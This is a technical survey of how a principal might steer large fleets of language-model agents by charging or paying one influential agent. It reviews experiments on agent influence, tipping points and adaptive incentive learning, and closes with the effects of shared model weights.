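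The largest team of this kind in the recent literature had one lead agent and 999 helpers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had the team write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from it. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, and the agents shared work through a code repository and a database.

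These are all command structures, in which the lead agent steers the others by giving them orders, so the three-level model doesn't apply to them directly. An orchestrator that sets its subagents' budgets is closer to the middle player in the older three-player chain, which has its own means of rewarding and penalising the player below.

The proof team resembled the model in a few ways. Anthropic's software sent the lead 19 automatic messages about the time remaining, and this pressure could reach the other agents only through the lead. Each message encouraged the lead to keep going but offered no payment. Prompts of this kind improved writing in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment. The helpers also used the database to claim tasks and share notes. When a helper picks a task because others have already claimed the rest, it is reacting to their choices much as a minor agent would.

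Developers have a practical reason to prefer commands to incentives. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs. They currently have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. The three-level model is about fleets of such peers, such as agents from different companies that share a codebase or a market, where no lead has the authority to give orders.

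## Whether populations of AI agents respond as the model assumes

The example in which the major agent slows to 6 and the others follow to 8 assumes that minor agents respond in a stable way and that a small push has a small effect. Several groups have recently measured how language-model agents respond to incentives, to one another's actions and to minorities that refuse to change. None gave incentives to one designated agent and measured how the others responded, so each experiment tests only part of the three-level model.

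### A choice between two rewards

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) had 20 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, choose one of 16 positions on a line, numbered 0 to 15, in each of 18 rounds. Each agent's prompt listed the payouts and its neighbours' positions. One reward rose steadily from nothing at position 0 to a peak at position 12. Agents could earn a separate bonus only at position 0, the target. They also earned a small amount for sharing a position with their neighbours. Qian tested all nine combinations of three reward sizes and three bonus sizes, running each combination eight times, for a total of 72 runs.

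The table gives the agents' average distance from the target.

| Bonus at the target | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

Qian was testing a formula in which this distance shrinks gradually as the bonus grows, but the measured distance dropped abruptly instead. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round of every run. When it was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near the peak.

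The formula also requires the agents to stay spread out, but they bunched together in all 72 runs. The variance of their positions would have been 21.25 if they had spread evenly. It never exceeded 4.85, and its median was zero.

When the two rewards were fairly close, the outcome could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, the group's average distance from the target was between 10 and 14.6 in seven of the eight runs and 0.3 in the other.

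Qian concludes that an intervention on such a population either switches it from one resting point to another or has no measurable effect. This describes this game fairly, but the payouts probably explain much of the all-or-nothing response. An agent that wants the most credits should pick the larger of the two separate rewards, and should switch when the other becomes larger. The three-level model rules this out for the major agent by assuming that the agent's cost is strictly convex. Bunching isn't a problem for the model either, since identical minor agents also choose identical actions there.

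In the three settings with perfect compliance, the bonus was at least twice the peak reward. Qian didn't test a bonus only slightly larger than the peak reward, so we don't know whether one would reliably make agents comply.

In a follow-up comparison, Qian started from a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4. Raising the bonus by 0.5 achieved nothing, while separately lowering the reward's slope by 0.5 brought every agent to the target in all eight runs. But lowering the slope cut the peak reward from 8.4 to 2.4, a far larger change than raising the bonus to 6.5. Both results would be expected if agents simply compared the two payouts. Qian labels this part exploratory.

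Qian paid every agent, so the experiment doesn't directly test influence. It does show what to expect if agents in a fleet have two quite different good options. Suppose a minor agent in the request-rate example has the cost $(x-10)^2+(x-m)^2$, where $m$ is the major agent's rate, but can also work on a separate copy of the code for 10 credits and then run at 10. If it stays, its best rate is halfway between 10 and $m$, at a cost of $(10-m)^2/2$. It therefore leaves once $m$ falls below about 5.5.

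| Major agent's rate | Minor agent's cost if it stays | Minor agent's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 5.6 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| 5.4 | 10.6 | 10 |

If a principal measured an influence weight of 0.5 while the major agent's rate was between 10 and 6, it would expect an average of 7.5 when that rate was 5, but the actual average would be 10. If the agents had different costs of leaving, they would leave at different points and the average would change more gradually.

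### How strongly one agent follows another

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) comes closest to measuring an influence weight. In the experiment, ten agents running on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, played six simple games over 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each. The agents couldn't send messages, but the researchers chose whose past actions each agent could see. They then estimated how an agent's next action depended on the previous average action of the agents it could see, accounting for its own last action and the actions of agents it couldn't see.

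| Game | Response to a one-unit rise in the watched agents' average |
|---|---|
| Hunt together, which succeeds only if all ten join | 0.66 |
| Pick numbers that add up to a hidden target | 0.49 |
| Contribute to a project that pays only above a threshold | 0.49 |
| Contribute to a shared pool | 0.38 |
| Try an unknown option or take a safe one | 0.16 |
| Go to a bar that is pleasant only if uncrowded | −0.10 |

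The negative figure for the bar is what one would expect of agents that share only a crowded service.

These are responses to an average, so the influence of any one agent shrinks as the number of agents observed grows. In the shared-pool game, an agent that sees four others would contribute about 0.1 tokens more if one of them contributed one more token. If it saw only the major agent, and responded to it as strongly as to an average of several agents, it would contribute 0.38 tokens more for each extra token from the major agent. A principal might therefore raise the influence weight by limiting what the minor agents see of one another.

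The figures also cover only one round, whereas the influence weight in the model is the total movement after the minor agents have adjusted to the major agent and to one another. That total could be larger or smaller than the one-round figures. Ilami and Heydari also fitted straight lines, even to yes-or-no choices, so their estimates can't reveal a jump in the agents' responses.

Letting agents watch one another can lower the group's total welfare. In the shared-pool game, total welfare was 9,299 when agents saw only the pool's total and 5,514 when everyone saw everyone, because the agents mostly copied low contributions. Among networks with 40 links, one with a few well-connected hubs did best in the three games where private and collective interests conflict, while two tight clusters joined by a bridge did 13 to 33 per cent worse. This is mildly encouraging for a principal that wants everyone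 to watch one agent, although no one paid the hubs to behave differently.

Influence also depends on what the other agents are doing at the time. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents. For eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages about a mathematics problem or a political statement with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers fitted a formula for the probability that an agent picks A:

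$$P(\text{A})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}},\qquad h=g+\sum_j c_j s_j.$$

Here $g$ is the agent's own leaning, $s_j$ is $+1$ if neighbour $j$ last picked A and $-1$ if it picked B, and $c_j$ is the strength of that neighbour's influence. For neighbours the prompt described as friendly, $c_j$ was between about 1 and 3, depending on the model and the type of question.

Suppose an agent has no leaning of its own and each neighbour exerts a pull of 1 on it. If its only neighbour switches from B to A, the probability that the agent picks A rises from 27 to 73 per cent. If it has five other neighbours who all favour B, the same switch raises that probability from 0.2 to only 1.8 per cent. One agent can therefore have a large influence while the others are split, but a negligible one once they agree.

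Neighbours had a stronger pull when their answer to a mathematics problem was correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a friendly neighbour's pull was 2.12 when its answer was right and 1.81 when it was wrong. A major agent might similarly lose some influence if the principal pays it to do something that the others have reason to think is a mistake.

The formula predicted an agent's next answer with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, on a measure that weights changed and unchanged answers equally. It also came close to predicting the overall mix of outcomes across groups. But groups with identical agents, questions and connections often ended differently, so even with a good formula, a principal may be able to predict only the odds of a result. El and colleagues list deliberate interventions on the agents' messages, connections or opinions as future work.

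### How gradual responses produce sudden changes

An agent can respond gradually while the group it belongs to changes suddenly. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied this with models that are now old. Each agent saw what every other agent had chosen between two arbitrary opinions, then chose again. If $m$ is the average opinion, from $-1$ to $1$, nearly all the models followed the curve

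$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[1+\tanh(\beta m)\right],$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. The curve is smooth for any finite $\beta$, but a large group behaves quite differently on either side of $\beta=1$.

Suppose one of 300 agents always chooses the first opinion. If $\beta$ is below 1, the others stay close to evenly split, and the fixed agent moves their average towards its own opinion by about

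$$\frac{\beta}{300(1-\beta)}.$$

That is 0.003 for $\beta=0.5$ and 0.03 for $\beta=0.9$. The influence weight is well defined and stable, but tiny.

If $\beta$ is above 1, agreement reinforces itself and the group settles on one side. At $\beta=1.5$ the average opinion settles at about 0.86 in one direction or the other. One fixed agent on the opposing side then shifts it by about 0.004. As the number of fixed agents grows, the average changes little until they make up about 9 per cent of the group, or 27 agents, and then the whole group switches. At $\beta=2$ it takes about 16 per cent, or 48 agents. (These figures ignore random fluctuations, which could tip a group somewhat earlier.)

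De Marzo and colleagues found that $\beta$ usually fell as groups grew, so a large fleet might be in the gradual range. However, El and colleagues found that every group they tested for this was in the self-reinforcing range, where agents tend to settle into firm positions.

A larger study shows the same pattern on networks, where each agent sees only its own contacts. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. Each agent's prompt included the number of accounts it followed that had already shared the post. The researchers chose some initial sharers, or seeds, at random and asked the other agents again whenever more of their contacts shared.

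Baumann and Starnini measured a single agent's behaviour before predicting the group's. They queried the model, Mistral 7B, 200 times for each combination of the number of contacts and the number that had shared, which came to about two million queries per post. The probability of sharing usually rose gradually as more contacts shared. It also depended on more than the fraction of contacts that had shared. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1 per cent of the time, but one that saw 20 of 100 share it did so 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

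Since the simulation asks an agent again after each new share, its chances add up. If the probabilities of sharing after one and two contacts have shared are $f_1$ and $f_2$, the probability that it has shared by then is

$$1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2).$$

With made-up values of 0.1 and 0.3, this is 0.37. Baumann and Starnini put these cumulative probabilities into a mean-field theory of cascades. Its predictions matched the full simulations well, including the share of seeds at which a post suddenly spread to most of the network. When they averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong.

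The success of the full prediction is less surprising than it sounds, because the agents had no memory and knew only the post and the two numbers. The measurements therefore captured everything that could affect their decisions. An agent in a working fleet also has a task history and its own view of the service, and a principal would have to measure how its response varies with those too.

### One prominent agent compared with many ordinary ones

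On networks where a few hubs have many contacts, a post reached at least half of Baumann and Starnini's agents only if 5.6 to 14.7 per cent of them (56 to 147 agents) shared it at the start. This is weak evidence against using one influential agent, because the researchers chose the initial sharers at random. Most agents on these networks had only three to five contacts, so each initial sharer was usually visible to less than 1 per cent of the network.

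If an agent that everyone watches shared a post, every other agent would at once count one more contact who had shared it. For a post that supported gun rights, an agent with three contacts shared 82 per cent of the time after one of them had, compared with at most 23 per cent for the other three posts. If the major agent's action led even 15 per cent of the network to share in the first round, that would match the number of random seeds that the most demanding post needed. Those agents would mostly be poorly connected, though, so more of them might be needed.

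Being visible may still not be enough for one agent to influence the others. An agent with ten contacts almost never shared after two of them had, so it would presumably ignore a single watched agent too. The prompt gave only a count, so the agents could not treat one contact as more important than another. An agent that merges the others' work has more influence than counting it as one contact would suggest, because its pace affects whether their work fits.

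In another test, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and tried to say the same one of two words. Each agent responded based on its last five meetings, using probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models rather than querying a model each time. Once a population had agreed on a word, the researchers replaced some agents with a committed minority that always said the other word.

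On the network with the most pronounced hubs, the number needed to overturn the agreed word depended heavily on where they were:

| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 260 |
| Random agents | 16.0% | 1,600 |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 3,490 |

Even the best-connected agent had at most 100 contacts, or 1 per cent of the population, so none resembled a major agent that the whole fleet watches. The results do suggest that an agent's position in the network can greatly reduce the number of agents a principal needs.

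The number of committed agents needed also varied widely around the medians. For six of nine word pairs, 1 to 32 committed agents were enough to move a population based on Llama 3.1 70B to the word it already tended to prefer. In 27 other cases, at least 95 per cent of the population had to be committed. One agent may therefore be able to move a fleet towards something the others already tend to prefer, but have no chance of moving it the other way.

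In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated people based on the histories of Reddit users and added agents that always argued for one side. With one such agent among 50 simulated people, the share who opposed the majority view was 10.4 per cent when nobody saw the agent's posts, 23.4 per cent when half did and 42.9 per cent when everyone did.

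In a separate experiment with 200 simulated people, 5 or 20 such agents had no detectable effect, but 40 did. The two results are compatible if an agent's reach matters more than the number of agents. He and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept. The effect varied widely by topic, and adding 80 agents to the group of 200 raised the opposing share by 33.2 percentage points for capitalism but 0.5 for feminism. The agents also argued their case in every post, which a merging agent doesn't do when it slows down.

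The majority-following curve gives a rough idea of how prominent one agent must be to tip a settled group by itself. In a group of 300 with $\beta=1.5$, the others would have to give its action as much weight as the actions of about 30 ordinary agents combined. With $\beta=2$, the number rises to about 57.

### What the results imply for steering

| Study | Influence weight | Small change in the incentive | Steering through one agent |
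|---|---|---|---|
| Qian | Not measured | No effect unless it changes which option pays best | Untested, since every agent was paid |
| Ilami and Heydari | Moderate, and negative when agents avoid crowds | Probably a small effect | Easier if minor agents watch few others |
| El and colleagues | High while the others are split, low once they agree | More useful early on | Most promising before the group settles |
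| Baumann and Starnini | Varies with an agent's number of contacts | Often little effect until a tipping point | Unlikely with a random agent, possible with one that everyone watches |
| Passaro and colleagues | Varies with position and with what the group prefers | Little effect below the critical number | Rarely possible without wide reach |
| He and colleagues | Rises with visibility | Not tested | Plausible if most agents see its output |

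The gradual and sudden results don't contradict each other, because the gradual ones mostly describe one agent's next decision, while the sudden ones describe a group after many rounds of mutual influence. Most of the sudden changes also involved a choice between two options. A request rate can change by small amounts, so the two games in which Ilami and Heydari's agents chose how much to contribute are a better guide to it than a choice between two words. The straight-line response in the request-rate example therefore remains plausible, but only near the rates at which someone has measured the response.

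If there is a tipping point, a principal needs to push clearly past it, because small adjustments on either side have little effect and the result near it depends partly on chance. Pushing further costs more. In the request-rate example, holding the major agent at 4 instead of 6 to leave a margin for error raises its loss from 16 to 36 credits.

A mistake may also be hard to reverse. When He and colleagues removed 80 agents after 10 of 50 rounds, only about 1 percentage point of their effect remained at the end. When the removal came after 30 rounds, 5.5 points remained, about as much as if the agents had stayed. A principal could therefore end an incentive once the fleet has settled at the right rate. But if the fleet settles at the wrong rate, ending the incentive may not correct it.

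### A direct test

A direct test would need a designated major agent, a numerical action such as a request rate, and minor agents that benefit from keeping pace. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared, rate-limited service as its motivating example, but its agents see only how many others held back in the last round. The test would add a merging agent whose pace everyone can see.

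The first stage would involve no incentive. Software would hold the major agent at a randomly chosen rate, such as 10, 9, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 0 requests a minute, and the researchers would record the rates at which the minor agents settled. The slope of the minor agents' rates against the major agent's rate would give the influence weight, and any bend or jump would show where that weight stops being constant. Some runs should lower the major agent's rate in steps and then raise it again, to check whether the fleet settles at the same rates in both directions.

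In the second stage, the researchers would let the major agent act freely and charge it for requests above a target. They would use the first stage to predict the minor agents' average before seeing it. Separating the stages matters because steering can fail either if the major agent ignores the charge, as models ignored many of the promised rewards in earlier experiments, or if it complies but the minor agents don't follow.

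The second stage would also compare what the minor agents know:

| Version | What the minor agents know | Average rate the model predicts in round 1 (influence weight 0.5, target 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Full announcement | The charge and the major agent's past rates | 8 |
| Observation only | The major agent's past rates | 10, then falling |
| No information | Neither | 10 |
| False announcement | A charge that the researchers don't apply | 8 if they believe it |
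| Ordinary agent paid | That the charge applies to an agent nobody depends on | 10 |

The false announcement would show whether the minor agents respond to their expectations, as the model assumes, or only to what they have seen. Paying an ordinary agent would show whether the effect depends on the major agent's position or whether any mention of a charge makes agents more cautious.

The researchers should treat each run as one observation, because agents in the same run influence one another. Suppose the fleet's average varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1 request a minute. With an influence weight of 0.5, slowing the major agent by 4 requests a minute should lower the average by 2, which the researchers could usually detect with about four runs at each rate. Slowing it by 1 should lower the average by only 0.5, and detecting that as reliably would take about 63 runs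 at each rate.

Detecting rare outcomes also requires many runs. If the fleet goes to the wrong resting point 5 per cent of the time, the chance of never seeing this is about two-thirds in eight runs and about 5 per cent in 60. The researchers should publish the outcome of every run, since an average of 9 could mean that every fleet settled at 9 or that half settled at 8 and half at 10.

With seven rates, 60 runs at each and 20 rounds a run, the first stage would take 168,000 model calls for a fleet of 20 and about 2.5 million for a fleet of 300. Qian's experiments cost about a third of a cent per call. At that price, the first stage would cost around 540 dollars for the smaller fleet and around 8,100 for the larger one, if each decision needs only one short call. Agents that wrote and merged real code would cost far more.

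Willis and colleagues had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which let them simulate groups of up to 256 agents without calling the models again. A researcher could have models write programs that set request rates in the same way, after checking in a smaller fleet that the programs respond to the major agent as the live models do.

The test should also vary fleet size to check that the influence weight stays roughly constant. If the weight were 0.5 with 20 agents but 0.03 with 300, the major agent's influence would be shrinking as the fleet grows, much as an ordinary agent's does.

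## Finding the incentive when the agents' costs are unknown

The theory assumes that the principal knows every agent's cost function, which is rarely true in practice. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) notes that agents may be unwilling to reveal their preferences, and some may not fully know them. But the principal doesn't need to know every cost function in full. To bring the minor agents' average from 10 requests a minute to 8, as in the request-rate example, it needs to know the influence weight and how strongly the major agent resists slowing down. It can estimate both by varying the charge and watching how the fleet responds.

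Suppose the major agent's cost is $(m-10)^2$ and the influence weight is 0.5, but the principal knows neither. It could proceed as follows:

1. It charges the major agent 2 credits per request for a while, then 4. The major agent slows from 10 to 9 and then to 8. Once the minor agents have adjusted, their average falls to 9.5 and then to 9.
2. The minor agents moved half as far as the major agent, so the principal estimates that $w=0.5$ and chooses a target of $10-2/0.5=6$.
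3. Each credit slowed the major agent by half a request, so slowing it by 4 requests takes a slope of 8.
4. The principal announces the charge of $8(m-6)$ and observes the new average.
5. If the average isn't 8, it revises its estimates and repeats the last three steps.

The principal should set the probing charges at random instead of relying on old records. If a fault in the service once slowed every agent by 3 requests a minute, the principal would estimate an influence weight of 1 from the records, even if the minor agents ignore the major agent. A random charge is unrelated to such faults, so over many rounds the principal can attribute the minor agents' response to the major agent's change of pace.

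The principal also has to wait for the agents to finish adjusting before it estimates their response. In the earlier example of agents that close half the gap each round, the average is still 9 one round after they first see the major agent at 6. If the principal treated 9 as the final response, it would estimate a weight of 0.25 and move the target to 2. The average would eventually fall to 6, well below what the principal wanted. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) avoids this kind of error by changing the incentive more slowly than the agents learn. It bases the incentives on how each agent's action affects the others, but leaves open how to estimate these effects from the agents' actions alone.

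### What an error in the influence weight does

If the principal believes that $w=0.5$ but the truth is 0.4, setting the major agent to 6 gives an average of

$$10-0.4\times 4=8.4,$$

and not 8. In general, if the principal wants a reduction of $D$ and its estimate is $\hat w$, it gets a reduction of $Dw/\hat w$.

| True influence weight | Average with the major agent at 6 | Rate the major agent should run at | Charge per request needed |
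|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.8 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Without noise, one correction is enough. The average fell by 1.6 when the major agent slowed by 4, so the principal learns that the weight is 0.4 and moves the target from 6 to 5. The major agent's loss rises from 16 to 25 credits. This correction relies on the response staying linear between those targets. If the minor agents could work on a separate copy of the code for 10 credits, as in an earlier example, a target of 5 would leave them indifferent between staying and leaving.

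Noise makes the correction much less certain. Suppose the fleet's average varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 1 request a minute, and the principal knows that the average would be 10 without a charge. One round with the major agent at 6 gives an estimate of $w$ with a standard error of 0.25, so a fleet average of 8.4 is hardly evidence against a weight of 0.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about six rounds with the major agent at 6, or 100 rounds with it at 9.

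Either way, the major agent loses about 100 credits in total, because its loss and the information gained both grow with the square of the distance it moves. Large probes are therefore quicker without reducing the total loss, but small probes keep the fleet away from any tipping point.

### How often to probe

If a principal stops probing too early, it may be stuck with a bad estimate of the agents' costs, but probing disturbs the service for as long as it continues. Vasileiou and colleagues, whose linear charges appeared earlier, propose a rule for when to probe and when to stop. They treat each agent's marginal cost as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. If an agent settles at some action under a charge of $p$ per unit, its marginal cost there must be $-p$, so each response gives one point on the marginal cost curve. The principal fits the coefficients by least squares. It discards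 responses at the limits of an agent's range, because an agent that has stopped sending requests would respond the same way to an even higher charge.

In each round, the principal checks how much information it has gathered. If the amount is below a threshold that rises over time, the principal issues a random charge and updates its estimates. Otherwise, it issues the charge that its current estimates imply. With the setting that Vasileiou and colleagues prefer, the number of random charges grows roughly like $\sqrt t\log t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. If the constant factor were 1, the principal would issue random charges in about 9 per cent of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4 per cent of the first million. They prove that the estimates almost surely converge to the true values and that the average squared gap between the actual and the ideal social cost shrinks to zero.

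The basic version of the paper's method assumes that the record of the charges is noisy and that agents respond exactly to each charge. With a fleet of AI agents, the principal knows what it charged, but an agent may respond differently to the same charge each time. Ordinary least squares then stays biased however much data the principal collects. To fix this, the principal issues each probing charge three times. It uses two of the responses in the estimate, where their independent errors remove the bias, and uses the other to check that the agent is far enough from its limits.

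In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a simpler version on three simulated agents that didn't affect one another. Over 100 runs, the errors shrank at about the predicted rate. But when the random charges varied too little, the average shortfall hardly improved during the simulation. A proof that a method eventually works may therefore be of little use to a principal with only a few hundred rounds.

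Both versions assume that the agents reach equilibrium in every round. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) requires only that, over time, each agent does about as well as it would have done by always taking the best single action. The principal starts without knowing the agents' preferences and learns them from the agents' responses to payments. It can learn only how much an agent prefers one action to another, but that is enough to predict the agent's choices. The number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* extends the approach of Vasileiou and colleagues to settings where actions change later conditions, for example by adding to a backlog of unmerged code.

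### Searching over incentives

When agents make long sequences of decisions, there may be thousands of possible payments. One approach is *bilevel optimisation*, in which an outer loop proposes incentives, an inner loop works out how the agents would respond, and the outer loop then adjusts the incentives to improve the principal's result.

The algorithm in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) adjusts the payments and a provisional plan for each agent together, instead of solving the principal's problem again for each set of responses. It also pushes the plans to meet a constraint, that each be as good for its agent as the agent's best response. It works out how a payment affects this constraint by comparing how often the agent would collect the payment under the provisional plan and under the best response.

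The algorithm needs to know every agent's decision problem, including its rewards, so it computes an incentive but doesn't learn unknown costs. It also assumes that the agents don't affect one another. Wei and colleagues prove that it approaches a stationary point, where no small change in the payments or plans helps. That point can be far from the best one, as they show in a simulation with two robots on a six-by-six grid. The robots preferred one destination, and the principal wanted to pay them to end up at two others.

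| Starting plans | Final payments to the two robots | Principal's final result, after payments |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot's best response to the initial payments | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.07 |
| The plans that are best for the principal | 3.23 and 4.36 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to comply, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 1.75 |

Starting from what the robots would actually do gave the worst result, and a smaller example in the paper helps to explain why. The principal gains 5 if one of two agents changes its behaviour and 6 if both do, and the agents require payments of 1 and 2. Paying only the cheaper agent is best, for a net gain of 4. But a search that starts with no payments stays at zero, because a small payment costs money and changes nothing. A principal whose agents respond in an all-or-nothing way, like those in Qian's experiment, should therefore try some large incentives as well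 as small adjustments.

### Steering agents while learning about them

Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, study a principal that steers a large population of agents. The principal knows what outcome it wants, but doesn't know the agents' existing rewards or how their actions change their circumstances. In each round, it announces extra rewards, observes what the population as a whole does, and follows one randomly chosen agent, whose rewards it sees with some noise.

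The principal keeps a set of models that fit the data so far. It picks the combination of model and target behaviour that promises it the best outcome, then pays the agents to move towards that behaviour. This leads to a good outcome if the model is right, and otherwise the agents' attempts produce data that help to rule the model out. The principal changes the target only when the amount of data on some situation and action has doubled, which gives the agents time to learn. It also adjusts the payments to cancel the agents' existing reasons to do something else, using a deliberately low estimate of their current rewards.

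When the agents use a standard learning method, the total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly like $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The principal has to keep making payments to offset whatever the agents would gain by reverting to their old behaviour.

The theorem assumes that how an agent's situation changes depends on its own actions and not on the population. This assumption fits an overloaded service poorly, because one agent's queue grows when others send requests. Widmer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

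### Neural incentive design

An incentive can also be a neural network that maps the state of the population to prices or rules. Corecco and colleagues train such networks by approximating a large population with an infinite one. In each training step, a forward pass starts with a guess at a typical agent's behaviour and repeatedly shifts it towards actions with higher rewards, until it is close to equilibrium. A backward pass retraces these steps to calculate how small changes to the network's parameters would alter the principal's result. Training then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves that result.

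The approximation error is of order $1/\sqrt N$ and affects both the principal's result and what an agent could gain by deviating. In one experiment, people on a beach wanted to be near a bar but away from crowds, and the method learned prices for each spot that reduced crowding. In others, a network with about 200,000 parameters chose how many items to sell in each round of an auction and what the winners paid. It earned more than a standard auction in which winners pay their bids, and did better than search methods that don't calculate gradients. With about 100 bidders, revenue was already close to the prediction for infinitely many.

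This method too needs a model of the agents, one that a computer can differentiate. A principal with many language-model agents would first have to fit such a model to their observed behaviour, and any error in the fit would carry over to the incentive. The agents also have to be interchangeable, so the model would have to represent a major agent separately.

### Paying only one agent

All these methods pay or charge every agent, or set rules that apply to all of them. A principal that can pay only one agent has fewer ways to steer the group. Vasileiou and colleagues charge each agent separately, so they can aim for any combination of rates within the agents' limits. With only one charge, the principal can't adjust each agent's rate independently, because changing the charge shifts all the rates together. For instance, if half the minor agents have an influence weight of 0.2 and the rest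 have 0.6, slowing the major agent to 5 brings the two halves to 9 and 7. The average is 8, but no charge on the major agent can bring both halves to 8.

In the request-rate example, the principal also doesn't need to know the influence weight if it charges each agent separately, because a charge of $4(x-8)$ on every agent works for any weight. If the principal pays only the major agent, any error in the estimated weight affects the result.

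The signal is weaker as well, because the minor agents move only a fraction $w$ as far as the major agent. The number of rounds needed to estimate the weight to within a given percentage grows like $1/w^2$. With the noise assumed above and the major agent at 6, reducing the standard error to 20 per cent of the weight takes about six rounds if the weight is 0.5 and 25 if it is 0.25. The principal still wouldn't learn how much the minor agents lose, because they would respond to the major agent in the same way if all their costs were 100 times larger.

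Guiding fewer agents can make learning easier, though. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of agents that shared a reward and gave only one agent an additional goal. They used a navigation task and Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and rely on conventions to interpret hints. In Hanabi, the additional goal was to follow a particular human convention. Guiding one agent achieved the additional goal more reliably than guiding all of them, with similar results on the main task. Liu and colleagues think this is because it is hard to learn compatible goals for several agents at once.

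This is the closest published experiment to steering a group through one agent, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The team shared a main goal, and the additional goal didn't conflict with it. In the request-rate example, by contrast, each minor agent loses 8 credits when the major agent slows to 6. The method also requires the designer to know in advance which agents influence which others.

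A principal with a good simulation could use it to test charges on the major agent before applying them to the real fleet. For each charge, the principal would have to compute how the major and minor agents respond to one another. Cui, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* that the obvious method, in which all players repeatedly switch to their best response to current behaviour, usually cycles instead of converging. Their alternative is *fictitious play*, in which players respond to the average of past behaviour.

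Suppose, for example, that each agent's best rate is 24 minus 1.4 times the fleet's average rate, because a crowded service makes requests less worthwhile. The equilibrium rate is 10. If the agents start at 11 and respond only to the last round, their rate goes to 8.6, 12.0 and then 7.3, further from equilibrium each time. If they instead respond to the average of all past rounds, that average goes from 11 to 9.8 and then to 9.96.

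Cui and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges, but only under strong conditions. One of these holds automatically if the major player doesn't affect the minor players, but then steering would be impossible. Another is that the major player's actions don't affect how the minor players' situations change. Fictitious play still came much closer to equilibrium than the obvious method in three simulated problems that didn't meet all the conditions, including one where a government encouraged people to take precautions during an epidemic. A principal could therefore use fictitious play to predict a fleet's response, but should check in the simulation that no agent could gain much by deviating from the predicted behaviour.

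## What shared weights change

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. A company that wants 300 agents often runs the same weights 300 times and gives each copy its own instructions and task history. When the agents are copies, we can't safely assume, as the three-level model does, that they are separate players, that the errors in their signals are independent, or that each agent considers changing its own action while the others keep theirs.

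### Training one agent or prompting it

In the request-rate example, the major agent has to slow from 10 requests a minute to 6 to bring the minor agents' average down to 8. Suppose the principal trains the major agent to prefer 6, and all 300 agents load the new weights. They all then prefer 6, so the average falls to 6 instead of 8. The principal should have trained the model to prefer 8. The influence weight no longer matters, because no agent has to follow another.

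The principal could load the new weights into the major agent alone, but then the agents would no longer share weights. Or it could train the shared model to slow down only when its job is to merge code. Some of that training may carry over to other jobs. If a fraction $g$ of the change in the major agent's preferred rate carries over to the minor agents, slowing the major agent by $s$ lowers the minor agents' average by

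$$s\,[\,w+(1-w)\,g\,].$$

The bracket acts as the new influence weight. With $w=0.5$:

| Share that carries over, $g$ | Effective influence weight | Average with the major agent at 6 | Rate the major agent should run at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The principal could estimate $g$ by using software to hold the major agent at 10 and comparing the minor agents' rates before and after the training.

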